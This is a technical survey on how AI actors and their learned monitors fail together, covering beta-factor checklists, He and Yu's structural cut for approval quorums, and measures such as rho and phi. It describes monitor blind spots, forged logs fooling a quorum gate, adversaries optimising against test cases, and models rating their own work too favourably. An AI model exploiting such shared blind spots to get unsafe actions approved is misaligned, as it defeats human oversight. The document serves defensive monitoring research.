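An actor and its monitor do different jobs and fail at different rates, so the model needs adapting. One way is to let β be the fraction of the actor's errors that the monitor will certainly miss because of a common cause. If m is its miss rate on the rest, then:

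P(joint failure) = P(actor errs) × (β + (1 − β)m)

Suppose an actor errs on 1 demand in 100, and 5% of those errors have a cause that also makes the monitor fail (β = 0.05). If the monitor misses 1 in 100 of the other errors, both fail on about 6 demands in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Improving the monitor on the other errors can't bring the rate below 5 in 10,000, so the result depends mostly on β, which engineers have to estimate.

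### Turning a checklist into a value of β

The most influential method for estimating β without failure data comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. A draft of part 6 (IEC, 1997) contains a checklist of features that protect against common causes, each worth a fixed number of points. Govardhan Rao counts 37 questions in eight groups, covering physical separation, diversity, complexity, analysis, procedures, training, control of the environment and environmental testing.

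For a control system's logic, the draft gives 4 points for separate circuit boards and 7 for different electrical technologies, such as a relay in one channel and a programmable device in the other. Using different designers who don't communicate with each other earns only 2 points, while training designers to understand common causes earns 5. A full set of environmental tests, including heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference, earns 20. These weights make sense for equipment that overheats or corrodes, but they would suit a learned monitor poorly, because vibration is unlikely to cause its errors.

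Engineers add up the points and look up β in a table:

| Total score | β for logic | β for sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

Hauge and colleagues report the same overall ranges for the 2010 edition. They complain that the method responds too weakly to individual improvements, since better separation alone may leave β unchanged. Near a threshold, however, a small improvement can change β substantially. In one of the draft's examples, a redundant system without diverse channels scores 44.5 points, which the table converts to a β of 5%. Half a point more would reduce β to 2%, and the next 24 points would make no difference.

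Frequent self-tests can justify a much lower β for the failures they detect. IEC gives the example of a cooling fan shared by all the channels. If the fan stops, every channel heats up, but the second may fail tens of minutes after the first. A self-test that detects the first failure can shut the system down before the second. In the draft's example of a diverse system with good self-tests, credit for the tests raises the score from 59 to 126 and cuts β for detected failures from 2% to 0.5%.

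A monitor that checks individual decisions doesn't get this warning. If the drone's network and the monitor both miss a person, they fail on the same image, so there is no time for a test to find one failure before the other happens. The lower β would therefore be unjustified when the shared cause is training data or a mistake in the specification.

### What the scores rest on

IEC acknowledged in the 1997 draft that it had no data on common-cause hardware failures to calibrate the method with, so it based the tables on "engineering judgement". It also restricted the method to hardware because it considered modelling software failures impracticable. The scope has hardly changed since. IEC (2010) described the method in the second edition as one for "hardware-related common cause failures", and IEC (2025) keeps the focus on hardware in a draft revision.

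Field data suggest that the scores can be too optimistic even for hardware. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They recommended β values between 11% and 20% for different groups of valves, dampers, detectors and transmitters, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's earlier handbook. All the new values exceed 10%, the maximum in the IEC table for such equipment.

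These estimates are uncertain too. Among the level transmitters, Hauge and colleagues found 54 dangerous failures that automatic checks had not detected, 13 of which belonged to three common-cause events. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. A second formula, which treats each event as only two failures, gives 13%, and a third, which relies on an assumption about the size of each group, gives 18%. Hauge and colleagues also counted some simultaneous failures of components that served different safety functions, which tends to overstate β for a redundant pair. The rates varied widely between installations, some of which had no common-cause events at all for certain equipment.

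Govardhan Rao argues the opposite, that the IEC method often overestimates β and leads engineers to add unnecessary safety features. Hauge and colleagues' counts are better evidence for offshore valves and sensors, but they don't settle whether the method overestimates β for railway signalling. Govardhan Rao also analysed past railway events and found that most of the common causes were operational, such as maintenance errors, whereas the checklist emphasises design. A signalling system could therefore score well on the checklist and still be exposed to the causes that matter most on a railway.

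Some engineers have adapted the scoring to software. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) scores a nuclear control system with little diversity in its software. It gives more weight to human error and software diversity, and allows β to go as high as 0.999. This gives a β of 0.568 for software and 0.123 for hardware. A high value for software is reasonable because identical programs given identical inputs will normally fail together, but the 0.568 comes from the chosen weights rather than from failure counts.

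Govardhan Rao notes that the IEC method has not kept up with artificial intelligence and proposes 33 additional questions to cover newer technology and safety practices more generally. Extra questions could reveal shared causes that engineers would otherwise overlook. But someone would have to compare the scores with actual failures to know how many points each answer deserves.

The nuclear industry can make such comparisons because an international project has collected common-cause events from plants in nine countries since 1994, as Hauge and colleagues describe. No comparable record appears to exist for learned actors and monitors, and one would be harder to build. Offshore operators typically test their safety equipment once a year, so they eventually find a valve that has stopped working. But when a learned monitor misses an unsafe action, the action proceeds and looks like any other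 approved action unless it causes visible harm and somebody investigates.

Investigators would then have to record the failure against the right component. Hauge and colleagues left logic units out of their estimates partly because plants had often logged faults in the logic as failures of the valve or transmitter connected to it. An incident report would similarly omit the monitor's failure if it attributed a harmful action to an AI agent without mentioning that the monitor had approved it. Learned components also change faster than valves. Ghanem recommends measuring ρ again whenever a model is updated, so a record that pooled several years of failures would combine many different pairs of actor and monitor.

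## Counting the common causes behind several approvals

Designers sometimes require several monitors to approve a risky action, hoping that they won't all be wrong at once. A beta factor summarizes the monitors' shared causes of error as a single fraction. If designers can list these causes individually, they can instead count how many would have to occur for enough monitors to approve an unsafe action.

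The number of approvals is a poor guide to their independence. AI reviewers can follow every rule of a voting procedure and still approve an unsafe action together because they share a model, a prompt or a source of evidence (He and Yu, 2026, *The Honest Quorum Problem*). *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) therefore counts the faults behind the votes and calls the result the Structural Epistemic Cut, or structural cut, written κ<sub>E</sub>.

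In one of their examples, an AI agent proposes to delete a spare copy of an orders database. Deletion is safe only if nobody is using the copy, but three queries are running on it. A cloud monitoring service wrongly reports none, while the network traffic log and the database's own status report both show the activity. Whether the reviewers catch the mistake depends largely on which of these sources they read.

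### Tracing faults to reviewers

Designers begin by listing the faults that could mislead a reviewer, such as an out-of-date metric, a corrupted document or a broken tool. Each fault must be a clearly defined event and appear only once. If two faults share an origin, the list must include that origin too, unless it lies beyond a boundary that the designers state. The list also contains one local fault for each reviewer, representing a mistake that affects no other reviewer.

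The designers then trace how information flows from each fault through databases, tools and summaries to the reviewers. The reviewers that a fault can reach form its epistemic fault domain. These domains can overlap, since one reviewer may depend on a metric, a search index and a prompt template. A fault could affect the verdict of any reviewer in its domain, but it won't necessarily do so.

The voting rule determines which groups of reviewers can authorise an action. An authorising group is minimal if removing any one member would leave too few approvals. A three-of-five rule has ten minimal groups, while a unanimity rule has only one, the whole panel.

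The structural cut is the smallest number of listed faults that together reach every member of at least one minimal authorising group:

κ<sub>E</sub> = min { |C| : C ⊆ B, and W ⊆ ⋃<sub>c∈C</sub> D(c) for some W ∈ 𝒲 }

Here B is the list of faults, D(c) is the set of reviewers that fault c can reach, and 𝒲 is the collection of minimal authorising groups. C is any subset of B, and |C| is the number of faults in it.

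### Two panels compared

Suppose five reviewers consider the deletion and three approvals are enough. Three reviewers read the monitoring service, one reads the traffic log and one reads the status report. The false metric reaches the first three, who can authorise the deletion even if the other two vote against it, so the cut is 1.

Now suppose there are only three reviewers, each with a separate source, and all must agree. The whole panel is the only authorising group, and each listed fault reaches at most one reviewer. It takes three faults to reach all of them, so the cut is 3, even though this panel is smaller.

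The cut depends on the voting rule as well as the evidence. If the three separate reviewers decided by majority, their cut would be 2. If the panel of five required four approvals, the false metric would reach only three of the four reviewers needed, and the panel's cut would rise to 2.

If a rule requires m approvals, the cut is the smallest number of faults that together can reach m reviewers. Designers can find it by working out the most reviewers that one fault can reach, then two faults, and so on, until they get to m. The cut is at most m, because m local faults, one for each reviewer, are always enough. If no single fault reaches more than r reviewers, the cut is at least m/r, rounded up.

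Requiring more approvals can therefore raise the cut, but it also blocks more safe actions. If each of three reviewers independently rejects 4% of safe actions, requiring two approvals blocks about 0.5% of them, and requiring all three blocks about 11.5%.

### Extra reviewers and newly discovered causes

Adding reviewers without raising the threshold can't increase the cut, provided the new reviewers don't change what the existing ones depend on. If the panel of five gains two reviewers with excellent evidence of their own, the three who read the monitoring service can still authorise the deletion, and the false metric still reaches all of them. More generally, any set of faults that reached an authorising group before the expansion still reaches it afterwards.

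Adding reviewers can even reduce the cut. Suppose two members who both read the monitoring service join the panel of three, and the threshold stays at three approvals. The false metric now reaches three reviewers, so the cut falls from 3 to 1. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a separate formal analysis of who can authorise an automated action, similarly shows that duplicating components within one trust domain adds no independent participants.

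Discovering a shared origin can't increase the cut either. In another of He and Yu's examples, two reviewers must agree, and each consults a different online service. If the list contains one fault for each service, the cut is 2. If designers then learn that both services query the same database, a single database fault reaches both reviewers, so the cut falls to 1.

Adding a fault to the list, or learning that one reaches further than expected, keeps every existing way of reaching an authorising group and may add new ones. The minimum number of faults needed to reach such a group can therefore only fall or stay the same, so an incomplete list can make a panel look more resilient than it is, but never less.

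Software packages can appear to have more independent witnesses than they do when those witnesses share a hidden origin. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) counts how many independent witnesses can confirm which source code a package comes from. Of 450 packages from npm, a JavaScript package registry, 16.4% appeared to have three witnesses, as did 32.3% of 300 packages from PyPI, the Python equivalent. When witnesses that depended on GitHub were counted as one, no package had three, and about 90% of the well-attested packages had exactly two.

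### When the cut limits the danger

A fault that reaches a reviewer may not mislead them. They might notice that the metric is a day old and reject the deletion. He and Yu therefore define a second number, κ<sub>S</sub>, as the smallest number of faults that can produce an unsafe approval. They prove that κ<sub>E</sub> ≤ κ<sub>S</sub>, so a cut of 3 means that at least three listed faults must occur before the panel approves something unsafe.

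The proof needs three assumptions:

- Authorisation alignment: approving an unsafe action always counts as a wrong judgement.
- Closed causal accounting: every wrong approval results from at least one fault on the list that has actually occurred.
- Complete conservative exposure: the map shows every reviewer that each fault really reaches, although it may include others.

Suppose some set of faults makes the panel approve an unsafe action. The approvers must include a minimal authorising group, and by the first assumption every member of that group is wrong. By the second assumption, each member erred because of a fault in the set, and by the third, the map shows those faults reaching those members. The set therefore reaches a whole authorising group, so it can't contain fewer faults than the cut.

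Causal accounting is the hardest assumption to justify for AI reviewers. If three reviewers share an unlisted flaw in their base model, it can produce three wrong approvals on a panel with a cut of 3. Designers could satisfy the theorem by recording three local faults instead, but they would then be counting one flaw as three.

### Checking the cut before an action runs

He and Yu turn the method into a gate called the Dependency-Aware Quorum Controller. Before a review, the controller can use the planned sources of evidence to choose a panel with a high enough cut. It repeats the calculation after the vote because reviewers may not have used their assigned sources. For example, a reviewer assigned to the traffic log might have read a cached copy of the faulty metric instead.

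If the panel votes against the action, the controller stops it without calculating the cut. If the panel approves, the controller uses logs to reconstruct what each reviewer depended on, then calculates the cut. The action goes ahead only if the panel has enough members and the cut meets the policy's minimum. That minimum can't be higher than the number of approvals required, so the controller rejects a policy that requires a cut of 3 from a two-of-three vote.

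When a panel falls short, operators can replace reviewers whose evidence overlaps, find separate evidence or change the voting rule. The new panel must then vote again. Adding more reviewers under the old threshold would not help.

The controller treats unknown dependencies as shared, so any resulting error makes the cut too low. It will therefore probably refuse some safe actions when its records are poor. This precaution works only for gaps the controller can detect. A forged or incomplete log may show two separate sources where only one exists.

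Calculating the cut exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. This is unlikely to matter for a panel of five with a few dozen possible faults, but it could matter for a large panel with many overlapping dependencies.

### Correlation limits in Semantic Quorum Assurance

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) had earlier proposed a rule based on the reviewers' past mistakes. For each pair of reviewers, the rule uses the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between their yes-or-no records of failure. It allows an action only if every pair's coefficient is below a limit, which is lower for actions that could do more harm.

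The approvals, weighted by each reviewer's expertise and calibrated confidence, must also reach a threshold. Reviewers in critical roles, such as a security auditor, can veto the action. A fixed algorithm chooses a panel with varied models and roles, and the gate reruns the algorithm to check that nobody has substituted a different panel. The gate also checks the reviewers' signatures and confirms that all the votes concern the same proposal, evidence and version of the system.

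Correlations can reveal a shared weakness that nobody thought to list, such as two models' tendency to misread the same kind of access rule. But they miss a fault in a data source that worked properly throughout the calibration tests. The structural cut can identify that source before it fails, if designers list it.

The two methods can therefore give different results for the same panel. In Semantic Quorum Assurance, every reviewer receives an evidence file compiled by the agent that proposed the action. If the list of faults includes an error in that file, that one fault reaches the whole panel, so the cut is 1 however low the correlations are. The reviewers might still catch the error, because each also receives system data relevant to its role.

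He and Yu acknowledge that correlations between pairs may not reveal failures shared by three or more reviewers. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of unsafe actions, and each pair misses 1% together, as independence predicts. All three could still miss that same 1%, which is ten times the 0.1% expected from three independent reviewers.

In a test on 500 cloud-administration scenarios, panels using the rule approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% when the proposing agent checked its own work. They also rejected fewer safe changes, 3.1% compared with 8.7%. Panels built from a single compact model approved 21.0% of unsafe changes, so having several reviewers was not enough. When He and Yu resampled the mixed panels' votes to simulate perfectly correlated failures, the rate of unsafe approvals rose from 0.3% to 8.4%.

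The 0.3% is only about two approvals in 600 trials, from 120 unsafe scenarios run five times each. The scenarios came from templates, and the correlations came from a calibration set with just 30 unsafe scenarios across three areas of administration, which is little data for estimating how often pairs of reviewers fail together. In the unsafe examples that the paper describes, the danger is also visible in the system's own data, so the test provides little evidence about panels whose members all receive the same false information.

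### What a high cut leaves open

The cut counts faults but doesn't measure how likely they are. Suppose one panel relies on a single database that gives a false answer once in a million decisions. A second panel has three reviewers who must all agree, and each uses a separate source that is wrong once in ten decisions. If the three sources fail independently, all of them are wrong once in a thousand decisions. The second panel has the higher cut, but its sources are a thousand times more likely to mislead every reviewer at once.

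He and Yu show how to derive an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe approval. Engineers find every minimal set of faults that reaches an authorising group, estimate the probability that all the faults in each set occur, and add up the results. The method doesn't assume that reviewers are independent, but for a set of several faults, engineers can multiply the separate probabilities only if the faults are independent.

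Reviewers with separate sources may also make the same mistake because the case is hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The method represents this as several local faults that happen to coincide. A cut of 3 therefore does not indicate how often three reviewers will misjudge the same hard case.

The result also depends heavily on what designers put on the list, so cuts are comparable only when they come from the same list. In one comparison, He and Yu give a cut of 2 to three copies of the same model that read separate evidence and decide by majority. Their list left out faults in the model, and including one would reduce the cut to 1. If designers also listed a flaw in the public data on which most language models train, almost every panel of language models would have a cut of 1, and the number would no longer help anyone choose between panels.

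The evidence for the method so far consists of proofs and simulations. In simulated cases with a faulty source, three reviewers who shared that source approved 97.3% of unsafe actions under a two-of-three rule. Giving them different model labels reduced this only to 96.8%, while giving them separate evidence reduced it to 6.7%. But the simulated reviewers were random draws with a preset chance of passing on the fault. The results confirm that the software behaves as the formulas predict, which is all He and Yu claim, but don't show how real models would respond.

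To find that out, they have specified a benchmark of 120 tasks, including the database deletion, but they report no results from real models. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) used real models on one synthetic payment task and found that, at equal safety, counting evidence sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%.

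## Measuring joint failure on labelled cases

Checklists and fault counts show what could make an actor and its monitor fail together. To measure how often this happens, testers need labelled cases, which are actions that somebody has already judged safe or unsafe. The rate is simple to calculate, but it depends on which cases the testers choose. Several common measures of dependence can also rank two designs in the wrong order.

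### Estimating ρ for an actor and its monitor

Ghanem proposes estimating ρ from two sets of unsafe actions. Testers collect one set by running the actor on a representative sample of demands. They seed the other independently, for example by having people plant errors. The monitor judges both sets, along with similar safe actions to measure its false alarms, and ρ is the ratio of its two miss rates:

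ρ = miss rate on the actor's own unsafe actions / miss rate on the independently seeded ones

Suppose an AI agent attempts 5,000 tasks and takes an unsafe action on 200 of them. The monitor misses 40 of those actions (20%) but only 10 of 200 seeded ones (5%), so ρ is 4. Multiplying the agent's 4% error rate by the 5% miss rate would predict undetected unsafe actions on 0.2% of tasks, but the actual rate in the sample is 0.8%.

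Ghanem recommends reporting ρ separately for each class of fault, with confidence intervals, because a monitor can be independent of an actor on one kind of error and closely tied to it on another. Here is the same example split into two classes:

| Fault class | Misses on the agent's own actions | Misses on seeded actions | ρ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1.0 (0.3 to 3.3) |
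| Exceeding permissions | 35 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 7.0 (2.9 to 17) |
| Both classes | 40 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 4.0 (2.1 to 7.8) |

All the excess comes from permission errors, so a second monitor that checked only permissions might be enough. The intervals are wide even with 100 actions in each cell. For deletions, the estimate is exactly 1, but the data are compatible with the monitor missing this agent's errors three times as often as errors made by others.

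Combining error classes can also make a monitor look dependent on the agent when it isn't. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of bad deletions and 20% of permission errors, whether the agent made them or they were seeded. If 90% of the agent's errors concern permissions but only half of the seeded ones do, the monitor misses 18.2% of the agent's errors overall and 11% of the seeded ones. That gives a ρ of about 1.7, although ρ is 1 within each class.

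### Choosing the reference cases

ρ is always relative to the seeded cases. If another team planted subtler errors and the monitor missed 20% of them, ρ would fall from 4 to 1, although neither the agent nor the monitor had changed. Testers could make a design look independent just by making the reference cases harder.

The joint failure rate of 0.8% doesn't have this problem, because it comes entirely from the agent's own tasks. Testers should therefore report it alongside ρ. The value of ρ shows only how far off engineers would have been if they had estimated the joint failure rate by multiplying the agent's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate on that reference set.

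Seeded errors written by a system closely related to the actor may resemble the actor's own errors, which would pull ρ towards 1 and hide the dependence. Ghanem also warns that an adversary who learns the test cases can optimise against them, and advises testers to keep the cases confidential and replace them regularly.

### Labels, context and what counts as a miss

A test on the actor's own outputs may still mislead if the monitor sees them in an unrealistic form. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate their own actions. In one test, a model that rated its software patches in a fresh conversation scored a working patch above a broken one about 99% of the time. The figure fell to 89% when the model rated each patch in the same response that produced it. The bias was much weaker for actions that other models or people had written.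 A test can therefore overstate how well a model will monitor itself if it uses a fixed set of outside examples or moves the model's own actions into a new conversation.

If the labeller overlooks the same unsafe actions as the monitor, those actions aren't counted, and ρ comes out too low. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) used fixed code as the labeller instead of a model. The code checked the results of agents' retail and financial tasks against rules such as refund policies and transaction limits. This works only for errors that someone can define precisely in advance.

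Case descriptions can also give away the answer. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of fixed rules and several language-model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The human-written descriptions of 126 of those 560 actions contained a word that hinted at the threat. Showing the descriptions to one judge eliminated all its misses on a set of 87 unsafe actions. Yang therefore hid the descriptions from the judges in the main analysis.

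Some monitors can refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 unsafe actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. Which rule is right depends on whether a person will review the action, which couldn't be determined from the test. Changing the rule reversed five of Yang's conclusions, so it makes sense to report the results under both.

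Testers also need to know which model version they tested, because results that mix two versions may not describe either one. When Yang sent 112 batches to one judge, 50 were answered by a different version from the one requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was a field in the record of each call.

### The phi coefficient and its maximum

For two monitors tested on the same unsafe actions, the phi coefficient, φ, is the correlation between their records of misses. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the actions, and both miss a share p₁₂, then:

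φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A φ of 0 means that the misses are independent. A φ of 1 means that the monitors miss exactly the same actions, which is possible only if their miss rates are equal. When the rates differ and p₁ is the lower one, the largest possible value is:

φ<sub>max</sub> = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

This maximum occurs when the weaker monitor misses everything that the stronger one misses. The monitors are then as dependent as they can be, and the weaker one adds no detections.

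### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses dependence as a number of layers. If several independent monitors each missed a share g of unsafe actions, n of them would all miss a share gⁿ. Yang sets g to the geometric mean of the monitors' actual miss rates and solves for the n that matches the observed joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Two independent monitors give n = 2. If two monitors miss the same cases more often than independence predicts, n is lower, so the pair might be equivalent to only 1.3 independent monitors.

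The joint miss rate can't exceed the miss rate of the best monitor in the stack. Complete dependence therefore gives the lowest possible value of n:

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 if all the miss rates are equal, and it rises as they move apart. One simple blocklist in Yang's study missed 85.7% of unsafe actions. When Yang paired it with the language-model judges, the floors were between 1.83 and 1.88, so the observed n of 1.91 to 1.97, which looks close to independence, could hardly have been much lower.

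### Two pairs of monitors compared

Suppose testers show 1,000 unsafe actions to monitors A and B. Each misses 100, including 50 that both miss. The testers show the same actions to monitors C and D. C misses 500, including all 50 that D misses.

| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Separate misses | 100 and 100 | 500 and 50 |
| Joint misses | 50 | 50 |
| Joint misses expected under independence | 10 | 25 |
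| ρ | 5 | 2 |
| Largest possible ρ | 10 | 2 |
| φ | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Largest possible φ | 1 | 0.23 |
| n | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| Floor for n | 1 | 1.62 |

Adding B to A halves the number of missed actions, but adding C to D doesn't reduce it, because C catches none of the 50 actions that D misses. Yet C and D look more independent than A and B when judged by φ alone, and ρ and n put the two pairs in the same wrong order.

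A difference between two monitors' miss rates limits how high φ can go. Replacing one monitor changes both its miss rate and how much its misses overlap with the other's, and φ depends on both. φ can therefore fall even if the overlap becomes as complete as the miss rates allow.

Comparing each measure with its extreme value ranks the two pairs correctly. φ is 44% of its maximum for A and B and 100% for C and D. Yang similarly rescales n by its position between its minimum and the actual number of layers, so that 0 means complete dependence and 1 means independence. On this scale, A and B score 0.30, and C and D score 0.

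To test for statistical significance, Nogueira and colleagues divide the difference between observed and expected joint failures by the standard deviation that chance would produce. The result, z, equals φ√(n − 1), where n is the number of cases. It is about 14 for A and B and about 7 for C and D. With four times as many cases in the same proportions, z would roughly double for each pair, but φ would stay the same. A large z is therefore strong evidence that some dependence exists, but it doesn't show that the dependence is large.

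### A reversal in real data

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested whether agents built on different models fail more independently. One agent handed its work to another, and each had to satisfy its own set of rules. The first agent always used one Mistral model. The second used that same model, a smaller Mistral model or a Google model. They ran 6,000 tasks for each combination. Neither agent was checking the other, so the amount of dependence may not carry over to monitors, but the same statistical problem applies to them.

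Alongside φ, they calculated the odds ratio, which is the number of tasks that both agents fail times the number that neither fails, divided by the product of the number that only the first fails and the number that only the second fails. The odds ratio is 1 when the failures are independent, so its logarithm is 0. Unlike φ, its maximum does not depend on the two failure rates. The maximum values of φ below follow from the published failure rates.

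| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | φ | Largest possible φ | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% | 37% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 6.66 |
| Smaller model, same vendor | 39% | 51% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 4.88 |
| Different vendor | 38% | 37% | 0.82 | 0.98 | 4.67 |

By φ, agents using models from different vendors were more dependent than agents using two different models from the same vendor, the opposite of what Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted. But the smaller Mistral model in the same-vendor pair failed alone on 757 tasks, compared with 225 for the Google model, and these extra failures lowered that pair's φ. The log odds ratios differ by only 0.21 in the predicted direction, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that changing the vendor helped or hurt once the models were different. By either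 measure, two copies of the same model were the most dependent.

The odds ratio has its own weakness, since it becomes infinite when one agent never fails alone. This happened in a smaller test with Grok 4.5 as the first agent. Grok failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, and the second agent failed on all 33 and on 80 others. Both agents failed on only 29% of the tasks with any failure, compared with 79% for the earlier pair from different vendors, yet the log odds ratio rose to 7.31, the highest in the study. Bhardwaj and colleagues got a finite value by adding half a case to each count, and they warn against comparing its size with the earlier results.

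No single measure works in every case, so testers help readers most by publishing the four counts. Readers can then calculate ρ, φ, n or the odds ratio, and see whether the result depends on only a few cases.

### How many cases a very low rate requires

Joint failures should be rare in a good design, which makes them hard to measure. If the joint failure rate is p, the probability of seeing none in N independent demands is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. This probability falls to 5% when N is about 3/p, so testers need about 3/p demands without a joint failure to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p.

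Claiming a joint failure rate below one in a million therefore requires about 3 million demands without a joint failure. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. The demands must also match the operational profile, and testers must recognise any joint failure. An agent that makes 10,000 tool calls a day would need 300 days to reach 3 million, and testing would have to start again if either model changed.

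Multiplying the actor's error rate by the monitor's miss rate appears to reduce the testing needed. If the actor errs on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands and the monitor independently misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 unsafe actions, the joint failure rate is below one in a million. Supporting both bounds with 95% confidence overall takes about 3,700 demands without an actor error and 3,700 seeded unsafe actions without a miss.

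But the seeded actions don't show how the monitor handles this actor's errors. If the actor errs on 1 in 1,000 demands, testing the monitor on 3,700 of those errors would require about 3.7 million demands, which removes the saving from seeding. Testers can collect errors faster by concentrating on demands that the actor finds hard. They must then weight the results to match normal use, which requires knowing how common each kind of demand is.

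### Failing to detect dependence

A test may show no significant dependence simply because the sample was too small. If each of two monitors misses 10 of 1,000 unsafe actions, independence predicts 0.1 joint misses, so seeing none is unsurprising. There would still be a 37% chance of seeing none if ρ were 10.

When there are no joint misses, the formula for n gives only a lower limit. Yang found no joint misses between the fixed rules and any of the judges on a set of 129 unsafe actions. The lower limits on n were between 1.39 and 1.56, well below the 2 that independence would give.

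To support a claim of independence, testers have to decide how much dependence is too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Yang tried this for four pairs, each combining the fixed rules with one judge, after the main analysis had found no significant correlation. Yang set the limits before the new tests but after seeing earlier results. The main limit required an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2.

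No pair passed. Three pairs had samples too small for them to pass even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1. One pair's 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02, compatible with anything from fairly strong negative dependence to strong positive dependence. Yang concluded that the study had detected no dependence but had not established independence.

A second limit required φ to be between −0.30 and 0.30, and all four pairs passed. As a check, Yang applied the same limit to pairs of judges already known to be dependent. One of these pairs also passed, despite an odds ratio of 8.5, so Yang rejected the limit, as the plan required. The pair passed because its judges missed very different numbers of the 560 unsafe actions, 8 and 95. With those counts, φ could not have exceeded about 0.27, even if the less accurate judge had missed all 8 actions that the other missed.

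### Linking autonomy to measured independence

Ghanem uses ρ to help decide how much AI systems that write, defend and test software may do without a person. The decision depends on how serious a mistake would be, how easily someone could undo it, how urgent the action is, whether an attacker could influence it, and whether an independent check exists. Fixed rules and formal proofs score best as checks. A learned monitor counts as an independent check only if its measured ρ with the actor is "acceptably close to one".

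These properties set the highest level of autonomy for each kind of action:

| Level | What people do | When the rule allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Learn of the action afterwards, if at all | Mistakes are minor and quick to undo, attackers have little influence, and an independent check has a ρ near 1 |
| Bounded autonomy | Set limits in advance, audit samples and halt the system if necessary | The action is too urgent for human review and is either reversible or independently checked, or it meets all but one of the conditions for full autonomy |
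| Approved autonomy | Approve each action | Mistakes are serious or hard to undo, and there is time for review |
| Advisory | Decide and act on the system's suggestions | No good independent check exists, and mistakes are serious or attackers have influence |

Manual operation is below these. For example, a system may rank security alerts by itself, but a person must approve changes to code that controls logins. People must always make some decisions, including whether to change the specification.

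Ghanem gives no acceptable value of ρ, leaving the person accountable for the system to choose it, along with the thresholds for the other properties. Ghanem acknowledges that this makes organisations hard to compare. With the same measured ρ of 3, one company could let its agent act alone while another required approval for every action. The accountable person could also choose the threshold after seeing the result, which Yang avoided by keeping to limits fixed in advance. The rule also does not specify whether the estimate or the upper end of its interval must be close to 1. In the AI agent example, deletions would pass on the estimate of 1.0 but could easily fail on the upper limit of 3.3.

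A ρ near 1 doesn't show that the monitor is good, either. A monitor that misses 60% of errors from every source has a ρ of 1, while one that misses 3% of the actor's errors and 1% of other errors has a ρ of 3. Choosing between them on ρ alone would favour the first, even though the second lets through only a twentieth as many of the actor's errors.

Ghanem also excludes any learned monitor drawn from the same generative substrate as the actor. This precaution is sensible, but it is based on the monitor's origin, whereas Ghanem argues elsewhere that independence has to be measured.

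Owners could derive the threshold from the harm they are prepared to accept:

largest acceptable ρ = acceptable joint failure rate / (actor's error rate × monitor's miss rate on the reference cases)

The AI agent in the earlier example errs on 4% of tasks, and its monitor misses 5% of the seeded errors. If the owner can tolerate an undetected unsafe action on 1 task in 250, ρ can be at most 2. The measured ρ is 4, so the agent would need a better monitor or less autonomy.

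## How closely learned monitors fail with the systems they check

A learned monitor may miss an actor's errors because both run on the same model, or because the errors are hard for any model to spot. Recent experiments have begun to separate these explanations by changing the model that does the checking. They show that a model is poor at detecting its own mistakes, and that using a different model reduces the dependence but still leaves a considerable amount. The dependence can also change after testers measure it, particularly when developers retrain the actor.

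### Two agents on the same model

The handoff experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues kept the first agent's model fixed and varied the second's. When both agents ran on the same Mistral model, at least one failed on 2,418 of 6,000 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90.0%. If they had failed independently, both would have failed on 14.6% of all tasks. The actual figure was 36.3%, so ρ was about 2.5, almost the largest value possible given the two agents' failure rates.

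The published counts for all 18,000 tasks show how the second agent did when the first failed and when it succeeded:

| Second agent's model | Both fail, as a share of tasks where either fails | Second fails when first fails | Second fails when first succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90% | 92% | 1% |
| Smaller model, same vendor | 74% | 97% | 21% |
| Different vendor | 79% | 87% | 6% |

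The odds ratios for these pairs indicated that using a different model weakened the association, but using a different vendor made no clear further difference. Even the agent from another vendor failed on 87% of the tasks that the first agent failed, so changing the model removed only a small part of the overlap.

Because the second agent continued the work instead of checking it, a bad handoff could have caused the second failure even if the two models shared no weakness. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which three agents worked on each task without seeing one another's output. Two agents on the same model still failed together on about 83% of the tasks where either failed, compared with 62% to 64% for agents on different models. Bad handoffs may have added to the dependence in the main experiment, but they can't account for all of it.

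The result applies most directly to a monitor that checks an action by working out what it would have done itself. Such a monitor will probably approve the actor's mistake if it would have made the same one. A monitor that tests the action another way, such as by looking up a transaction limit, might catch an error that it would also have made. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

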